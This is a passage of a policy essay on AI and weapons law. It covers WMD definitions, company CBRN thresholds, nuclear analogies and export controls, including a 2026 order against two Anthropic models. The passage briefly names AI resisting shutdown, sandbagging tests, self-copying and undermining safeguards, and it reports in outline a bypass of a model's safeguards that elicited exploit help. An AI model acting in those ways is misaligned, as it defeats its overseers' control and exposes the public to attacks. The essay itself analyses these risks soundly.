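Kallenborn argues that swarms cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Communication between the drones makes this worse, because one that mistakes a civilian lorry for an army transport can pass the mistake to all the others. This is a good reason to restrict swarms, but the 1948 definition does not depend on whether a weapon can make this distinction. Better software could also fix the problem and leave the swarm just as lethal.

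Section 2332a is easier to apply. It covers a single drone carrying one grenade, whether AI or a person steers the drone, because a grenade is a "destructive device". The statute applies only to people who act without lawful authority, so it does not restrict armies, the most likely owners of a large swarm.

States can examine such weapons without classing them as weapons of mass destruction. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether any new weapon is lawful, whatever its scale. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) concludes in its section on law that a review of a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets would probably have to cover the software as well as the hardware. But the United States has not joined the protocol, and the prevailing view is that the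 duty does not bind states outside it. Software that keeps learning in the field may also stop behaving as it did when the reviewers approved it.

A general-purpose model does not meet either definition, because it is not a weapon. Its developers build it to answer questions and write code, and it destroys nothing unless somebody uses its output to make or aim something else. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to serve a violent federal crime or knows that the pupil plans one. A company whose model answers an anonymous stranger will normally have neither the intent nor the knowledge. The law therefore does not cover a careless supplier, and people who worry about AI and CBRN weapons want to close that gap.

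The uncontrolled system is harder to classify. If a future AI resisted every attempt to shut it down and killed as many people as an atomic bomb would, nobody would be using it, and a weapon is ordinarily something that one party uses against another. Diplomats could stretch the word "weapon", which the 1948 text leaves undefined, but prosecutors could not easily do so because Section 2332a punishes "a person". The remedies fit even worse than the wording, because somebody must be in charge of a weapon for a state to renounce it, an inspector to count it or a court to punish its owner. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* avoids the problem by counting as "loss of control" any autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

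### Whether AI helps people make such weapons

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that turned this worry into a legal definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (numbers set during training), that could do many kinds of work. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition included such models even if they had safeguards.

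This was an effect test, which developers can't apply to an unfinished model. Biden's order therefore used the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department on any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations to train, or 10<sup>23</sup> if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The second threshold was a thousand times lower because of concern about biological weapons. The companies had to report their security measures and the results of safety tests, but they did not need permission to proceed. The order also told officials to set standards for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, since a would-be attacker has to buy materials. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made its reporting requirements into a permanent rule.

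Gladstone AI, a small American company, used the WMD label more freely in a report for the State Department, published in March 2024. According to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report*, Gladstone asserted that advanced AI was creating new categories of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risk. "WMD-enabling" means that AI helps people build or use such weapons, while "WMD-like" means only that the harm could be on a similar scale. Gladstone's two main concerns, neither of which depends on chemical, biological or nuclear materials, were that someone could steal an advanced system from a poorly guarded laboratory and use it against the United States, and that a laboratory could lose control of its own system.

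Gladstone's proposed remedies did not come from the law on weapons of mass destruction either. It proposed interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, then a new American regulator and eventually international rules. The label conveyed alarm, but the proposals would have needed new legislation whatever Gladstone had called the danger. Congress did not create the regulator. Gladstone had spoken to some 200 people in governments, cloud companies, laboratories and safety organisations. Those conversations are good evidence of how worried insiders were in 2023, but not of what the models could do.

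AI companies have tried to answer that narrower question by setting thresholds in their safety policies. A threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, and the company promises stronger safeguards for any model that may have it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had similar pairs of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Those below come from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July and from OpenAI's governance framework.

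| Company | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | The model replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design and use a new agent, with consequences at least comparable to Covid-19's |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known chemical or biological threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological one without human intervention |

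These thresholds work as triggers, as threat categories do, but a company writes them, applies them to itself and may change them. Anthropic's safeguards for known weapons include software that screens conversations and blocks dangerous answers, checks on users who ask for exemptions, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for new weapons in May, after making a larger change in February. Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It now distinguishes what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit alone to the industry-wide measures. It argues that if careful companies paused, careless ones would set the pace. That may be right, but a remedy that depends on competitors'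 conduct is weaker than a licence or a ban.

Testers can judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for known weapons by measuring how much it improves people's work. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks involved in making a biological threat, some with only the internet and some with GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but these differences could be due to chance. In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. The trials differed in design, so together their results do not show a trend. Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards because it could no longer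 rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

A better plan does not by itself give a group a weapon. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) surveyed and interviewed specialists and held a workshop with them. They concluded that AI was changing the spread of these weapons gradually and had not yet revolutionized it. They explain that AI helps most where the work is already digital. Biotechnology companies can turn a germ's genome into data, but a bomb-maker still needs the uranium. Someone who has made a dangerous agent must also deliver it effectively, and a group that could do all this may not want to.

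Their evidence is expert opinion, gathered in 2024 and 2025 about the following five to ten years, and models have improved greatly since then. The argument about physical obstacles has held up better than any estimate of what chatbots know, but laboratory automation is its weak point. A model that could order materials and run the equipment itself would remove some of the obstacles, and OpenAI's highest CBRN tier is partly about this.

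### What the CBRN list does to priorities

The CBRN list gives testers something definite to test. Chemists know the steps for making a nerve agent, so they can write questions about each step and mark the answers. The list also brings in agencies that already understand the weapons, whereas no agency has decades of records on software that deceives its operators. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a company cannot judge its own model's answers without a government's help. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a filter for nuclear conversations with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal. In preliminary tests the filter distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones 96 per cent of the time.

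The worry is that a familiar list draws effort away from dangers that aren't on it, such as loss of control, the concentration of power in a few hands, and harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI's successive policies give this worry some support. In its first framework, OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, it tracked three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through its other rules. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

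OpenAI also created a lower tier of "research categories" for dangers that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Four of the five were about a model's own conduct: working alone for long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, copying itself and adapting, and undermining safeguards. The newer governance framework has separate tiers for loss of control, but most are still "exploratory". OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation, which it regards as a new area of risk, is also exploratory.

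OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk, half of the CBRN list, down to its lower tier of research categories. Anthropic's 2026 thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons, although its 2025 policy used the full abbreviation. Both companies adapted the inherited list, keeping the part where a chatbot's help might make the most difference. OpenAI says it puts biological tests first because the possible harm is greatest. It is also easier to grade an answer about nerve gas than to detect a model that is hiding its abilities, and that would be true even without a CBRN list.

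The most serious rating so far has gone to cybersecurity, a danger that the list omits. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had been rewriting its safety framework as the model approached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. That much monitoring for hacking shows that OpenAI is not focused only on chemical and biological weapons.

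Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for misaligned systems, meaning AI that could sabotage its developer's work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. Another threshold covers AI that automates research so fully that it could upset the global balance of power. At that level, Anthropic recommends, but does not promise, controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. This partly addresses the problem of concentrated power.

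Slow harm is the clearest omission, caused more by the effect test than by the list. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, a measure that matches California's AI law. A model that gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people might kill far more than 50 of them without causing such an incident. Mauroni's proposed test for weapons of mass destruction required mass casualties at one moment in one place, so it also excluded fentanyl. Both companies have usage rules and monitoring that can address slow harm, but such harm will not meet the threshold that triggers the strongest safeguards.

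The thresholds that companies publish are only an indirect guide to their priorities. Counts of the tests they run, and of the people who work on each danger, would be better evidence on whether CBRN work crowds out work on other dangers. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on the companies' frameworks, according to GovAI. They may therefore have adopted the companies' choices about what to measure.

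### Whether AI needs institutions like those for nuclear weapons

People have compared AI to nuclear weapons to argue both for international inspection and for a race to build advanced AI first, so the comparison alone cannot settle which a government should choose. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI proposed an international body for the most advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. But in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to reach advanced AI first. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

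Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance, and followed up their references. The 43 works that met the criteria fall into four groups, covering the first years of atomic energy, the strategy of rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on safety regulation are the most optimistic and draw mainly on nuclear power stations, where an operator has to show that a plant is safe before running it.

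Hatz's finding that the comparison is useful even without a close likeness rests on cases like these. Some strategists have borrowed the idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be ruined, to argue that a country might hold back from seeking dominance through AI if its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Other writers draw a warning from the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the body whose remit the 1948 definition later defined. The plan would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as a way to preserve the American lead. The lesson that rivals will refuse an agreement that locks in one country's advantage holds for AI whether or not a model resembles a bomb. Because statesmen once seriously discussed giving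 up a monopoly on atomic weapons, a proposal for international control of advanced chips is also harder to dismiss as naive.

The review's sample leans towards people who found the comparison useful, because writers who think it worthless seldom write papers that draw lessons from it. Hatz also excluded works arguing that existing agreements or law should expand to cover particular AI applications, such as AI-enabled weapons. Given these limits, the review shows that the analogy is useful for thinking but leaves open whether it is wise to place AI in a nuclear category.

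In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs time and space to deal with the many threats that advanced AI may pose. But Gibbons finds one part of the comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a leading AI company can likewise decide to release a powerful model that may eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model is indirect, because it comes later and through other people's misuse, and a public release has no nuclear equivalent. Still, both arrangements give one person a great deal of responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

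The parallel is not exact, because a company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman in November 2023, although he was back within five days. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to withdraw two released models. But Gibbons has used the nuclear comparison to draw attention to concentrated power, one of the dangers that critics say the CBRN list hides, so borrowing an analogy can have the opposite effect from borrowing a list of weapons.

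Critics who reject the comparison altogether usually rely on three differences. The first is that nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military equipment, while AI is useful throughout the economy. A government can ban almost everyone from owning a warhead without losing anything, but a similar rule for AI would stop hospitals and schools from using it. For the same reason, most of the scholars Hatz reviewed do not think competition in AI as a whole is an arms race. The objection is strong against bans but weaker against rules like those for nuclear power, which also has civilian benefits and which governments license plant by plant.

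AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Governments built the first atomic bombs and kept the factories and the secrets, whereas private companies develop the leading AI models. An agreement among states would bind those companies only if each state could control its own. AI is also harder to detect. Inspectors can measure radiation and weigh uranium, but a model is a file that someone can copy, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even for physical material. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its irreversible, worldwide harms, but thinks agreements like arms control treaties may be too slow for something that spreads so easily.

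Several of the works in Hatz's review respond to the problem of detection by proposing controls on chips. Only a few companies make the advanced chips that AI training needs, and chips are physical objects, so governments could monitor them roughly as they monitor uranium. One of the works, a study of arms control verification, suggests that inspectors could then handle detection as well as they have for nuclear weapons, provided that states develop the methods in advance. The parallel with uranium fails in two ways. Chips give off no radiation that would help an inspector find them, and once someone publishes a trained model's weights, other people can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

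*Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's CISAC, argues that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes a comparison with nuclear winter instead, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. This analogy allows for harm that spreads slowly and indirectly, which the single-incident thresholds miss.

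In October 2026, LaRoche and Panda argued in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The dates support them. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in August 1946, eleven years before the IAEA began work and twenty-two years before states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could act quickly because the government already owned the plants, the bombs and the secrets.

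## Export controls: encryption, hacking tools and AI models

The American government does not own the leading AI models, so when it wanted to stop two of them in June 2026, it turned to export law. This law forbids sending certain goods, software and know-how abroad without a licence.

The United States has two main export control lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers weapons and military equipment. The Commerce Department's list covers *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as precision machine tools and advanced chips. Both lists are type tests, written as technical descriptions. Commerce also applies a test closer to motive, under which an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for certain purposes, such as making a missile or a chemical weapon. The department can remove any doubt about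 what an exporter knows by telling it directly in an is-informed letter.

Know-how can reach a foreigner without crossing a border, so the rules include *deemed exports*. If an American company shows a Chinese engineer in its Arizona factory how to build a controlled machine, this legally counts as sending the instructions to China. The rule applies to source code, the form of a program that people write and read, and to "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. It exempts permanent residents, refugees, and information that anyone can obtain, such as the contents of a published book.

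Export controls suit an exporter who can withhold a product, knows who wants it and can wait for a licensing decision. Long before AI, software makers often met none of these conditions.

### Encryption as a munition

During the Cold War the main users of encryption were armies, diplomats and spies, and the US government put it on the Munitions List with tanks and missiles. By the early 1990s companies wanted to build it into software for email and online shopping. The list covered nearly any program that could keep a message secret, whoever the customer was, so a software company needed an export licence from the State Department, much as an arms dealer did. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and so had an interest in weak encryption abroad.

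From 1992 the government quickly approved mass-market software for export if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. Forty bits allow about a trillion possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and two larger computers to search for the key to a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser, and found it in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours.

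Companies had to design their products around the limit. Netscape made a browser with 128-bit keys for North America and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. When it put the strong version online in 1996, it asked people for their names, addresses and a declaration that they were citizens or legal residents. Many Americans settled for the weak version because it was easier to get. Lotus exported a version of its office software with 64-bit keys but gave the NSA the means to recover 24 of the bits, so the agency had only 40 left to guess.

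Foreigners could get strong encryption despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Customs officers investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

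The rules were hardest to defend when they treated printed and electronic copies of the same material differently. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export a well-known textbook on cryptography, but that a disk holding the source code printed in the book was a munition. Officials later told Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, that he could send a chapter of his textbook abroad on paper but needed a licence to send it in electronic form.

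Junger sued, as did Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who as a graduate student in 1992 had asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Both argued mainly that source code is speech, so requiring a licence to publish it is censorship in advance. A federal judge in California agreed with Bernstein in 1996. In May 1999 an appeals court upheld that view by two votes to one, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. But the full court then withdrew the ruling to hear the case again.

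By that time the government was loosening its controls. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. At first the department let companies export 56-bit products only if they worked on systems through which the authorities could recover keys. Few customers wanted such systems. In January 2000 the department let companies export most retail encryption of any strength after a technical review, and let people publish source code online if they notified the government. The court sent Bernstein's case back without a final ruling. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in Junger's case, that the Constitution protects source code, but the department had already changed the rule he had challenged.

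The controls did help the NSA. They probably delayed strong encryption in mass-market software by several years, which mattered because most people, including most criminals and many foreign officials, use their software's default settings. But the controls also weakened security long after this benefit ended. Web servers kept accepting export-grade keys for years after anyone needed them, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers into using those keys, which took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing to break. About a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted still accepted them.

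### Intrusion software and the researchers it caught

In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto found that someone had sent FinSpy, a commercial spyware program, to activists from Bahrain. Other companies were selling similar tools to governments with poor human rights records. Britain proposed adding these tools to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the group did so in December 2013. Its 41 member countries agree by consensus on which arms and dual-use goods to control, then apply the lists through their own laws.

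The new entry defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then either to take or change data or to make the machine run instructions from outside. The drafters saw that this described a great deal of ordinary security work, so they left intrusion software itself unrestricted and controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate it, along with the technology for developing it.

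That distinction was too subtle to protect the researchers. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often writes a short piece of code to prove that an attacker could exploit it, and this code meets the definition of intrusion software. Explaining to the program's maker how the code works may mean sharing technology for developing such software. Sharing it with a maker in another country is an export, and sharing it with a colleague in the same office who is a foreign citizen is a deemed export.

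In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export these items to any country except Canada, and said it would normally refuse applications involving undisclosed flaws. It received more than 260 comments in two months. The drafters had aimed the rule at a few spyware dealers, but the people who repair the flaws those dealers exploit had the most exports to declare. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Companies that sell tools for testing a customer's defences would also have needed licences, because such tools work by attacking those defences.

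The department never put the draft into force. In 2016 the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate, and in December 2017 the members agreed on three changes. They replaced a broad phrase about operating or communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which describes an attacker's equipment better than a tester's. They also excluded technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and ordinary software updates, which, like intrusion software, make a machine run instructions from outside.

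The American version followed in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022. It kept the licence requirement but exempted most exports to most countries, with tighter conditions for governments such as China's and Russia's. An exporter loses the exemption if it has reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a computer without the owner's permission. The revised control therefore depends on a tool's purpose as well as its type, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's control of chlorine does.

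The eight years this took count against careful procedure, but because the department published its draft before enforcing it, the people affected could explain the mistake before it did them much harm. The controls did cause some harm elsewhere. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it could not be sure how Japan's version of the controls applied. They also achieved some of what Britain had intended. In 2016 Italy cancelled the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, which then had to apply for approval of each sale outside Europe.

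### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defending software. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way round one of Fable's safeguards. This method got the model to point out flaws in software and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit one.

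At 5.21 pm on the Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the danger.

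The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address shows roughly where customers are but not their citizenship, and the letter covered foreigners inside the United States. Even a passport would not have been enough, because a Canadian with permanent residence counts as a US person, while a Canadian on a work visa does not. Many users never deal with Anthropic at all, because their employer's software passes requests to the model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that such connections, including those of autonomous software agents, might also count as access. Facing possible criminal penalties and given no grace period, Anthropic switched both models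 off for everyone.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The section allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required, so the choice of a letter was sound. But the act also sets up an earlier step, in which such technologies are identified through interagency review and public comment. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, on what basis he could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

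The other ground was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use the regulation against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The government can answer that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer could get an account through a company in Singapore or Dubai. But the officer could just as easily use a company in Delaware, and the order did not restrict American customers.

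### Why remote use had not counted as export

For years, the Commerce Department had distinguished between using software remotely and receiving a copy of it. A foreign accountant who uses American tax software on a server in Ohio, for example, receives a completed form but not the program. In 2009 the department advised that renting out computing power over a network is a service and falls outside its rules. It took much the same position in 2011 and 2014 on software that foreigners can use but cannot download. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in a 2016 rule the department declined to treat potential access to technology as a release of it, because potential access reveals nothing.

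A customer who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. If the customer receives only the answer, it is hard to say what Anthropic has exported.

Harvard Law Review considers two replies that the government might make. One is that access to a model can in time amount to acquiring part of it through *distillation*, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although engineers can with great effort work back from it to the source code. A laborious route to the technology does not normally count as release.

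The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the other reply, that a particular answer may itself be controlled technology, for instance if it explains how to make a listed item. This is the better argument, because the answer does cross the border. It also fits the danger, since a foreign spy service could use a working attack on a power company without ever seeing the model's weights. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that they helped people make, so even an answer about a recipe needed a licence.

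### Partial release, withdrawal and a lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order because defenders had also lost access to the models. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the main public bodies that test frontier models, lost access to systems it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

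On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained unavailable. The decision shows that licensing works when officials can vet a short list of known customers. They could do this for Mythos, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable, but not for Fable, which was intended for the general public.

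Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Access returned on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable passes blocked requests to an older, less capable model.

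An American customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued on 23 June. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, who could no longer do their work. It argued that the department had exceeded the 2018 act, among other laws, and that sanctions law protects "informational materials", an argument related to Bernstein's. The 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the constitution, which is harder than showing that they made a bad decision.

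No judge ruled on these questions. Legion dropped the case once it had the model back, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane confirmed (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Bernstein, by contrast, had obtained several rulings before the government changed its rules.

### What the government got for it

The government had reason to worry. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly every human expert. Fable is the same model behind a set of filters, so a serious hole in the filters would give the public abilities that the company had judged fit only for selected defenders. Officials had heard of a hole three days after the launch. If it was as bad as they feared, publishing a draft rule and allowing two months for comments, as in 2015, would have been too slow to help. An executive order of 2 June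 had asked companies to cooperate before releasing such models but gave nobody the power to stop a release.

A senior official also blamed Anthropic's conduct, saying its reaction to the concerns had damaged the government's trust, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

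The public evidence suggests a smaller danger. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence. But it also says the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong, and the department then lifted the order after one added filter. If officials saw proof of a greater danger, they have not described it.

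The order nevertheless produced results quickly. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious breaches promptly, to set aside computing power for official tests, and to share threat reports before publishing them. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of breaches with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which neither companies nor governments had. Some of this extends nearly two years of earlier cooperation and might have happened without the order. The effect on other companies is easier to attribute to the order. Kessler told the committee that developers now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate, and in the same weeks OpenAI released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

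The remedy had little to do with these gains. Export licences control which foreigners may have something, but the government wanted a better filter, which protects against American criminals as much as Russian spies. Export law gives officials no direct power to order a filter, so they got one by making the alternative unbearable. This leverage worked because Anthropic was willing to negotiate and could fix the problem in two weeks. With a company that could do neither, the government would have been left with a ban on foreigners and the same danger at home.

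### Secrecy, and one company

Is-informed letters are usually private because they often concern a suspect buyer, and publishing the letter would warn him. This letter concerned no particular buyer, and hundreds of millions of people noticed within hours. Secrecy hid only the government's reasoning, until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Other developers could not tell what Anthropic had done wrong, so they could not check whether their own models had the same fault.

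Kessler said that letters of this kind do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That appears to be the practice, but it developed for narrow restrictions on particular shipments. A worldwide recall of a commercial product is a much larger decision for one department to take alone. The four members of Congress also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. If weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic claims, a consistent rule would have covered them too.

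Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk that February. The publicly known facts do not show whether hostility played a part. The official may have taken a safety report seriously and been ready to send the same letter to any company, or may have welcomed an excuse to act against this one. A published standard would have allowed outsiders to tell which was the case.

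Naming one company is not objectionable in itself. In November 2021 the Commerce Department added the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. A committee of several agencies votes on the list, and a listed company can apply for removal. The department publishes its reasons with the names, so NSO knew what it was accused of. Mayer Brown points to a similar mechanism for technologies, a category in which the department can publish a temporary control while it works out a permanent one. In January 2020 the department used it for a kind of software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images.

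The bureau's ordinary work was meanwhile moving slowly. S&P Global reports that by July the bureau had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, while it asked Congress for 147 per cent more enforcement money. The gap in listings was the longest since 2008, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The June letter did not cause the gap, which began eight months earlier. Representatives of both parties asked why officials were not writing rules, and Kessler replied that more regulation does not mean more security.

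### Rules for remote access since June

Congress was already working on this gap in the law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the bill went to the Senate's banking committee. It would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked this power. Supporters of the order could say that Congress sometimes spells out a power an agency already has, but that is harder to argue when the agency has spent years denying it. The bill would settle whether the department can control remote access, but not whether a letter to one company is a good way to regulate an industry.

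In November the department followed with a more conventional rule on remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the licence requirement to the physical chip and does not declare that renting one is an export. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. A data centre that begins such service later also needs a licence.

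This rule fits its subject much better than the June letter did. Chips are physical goods, sellers usually know their buyers, and a company's headquarters are easier to look up than a person's citizenship. The rule also gives businesses a specific number to check themselves against. It took effect immediately, on 19 November, but data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public has 60 days to comment. It still depends on sellers finding out who ultimately rents the machines, which a determined customer can disguise. The bureau is responsible for the export category, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, with writing this rule, the bureau's most important of the year.

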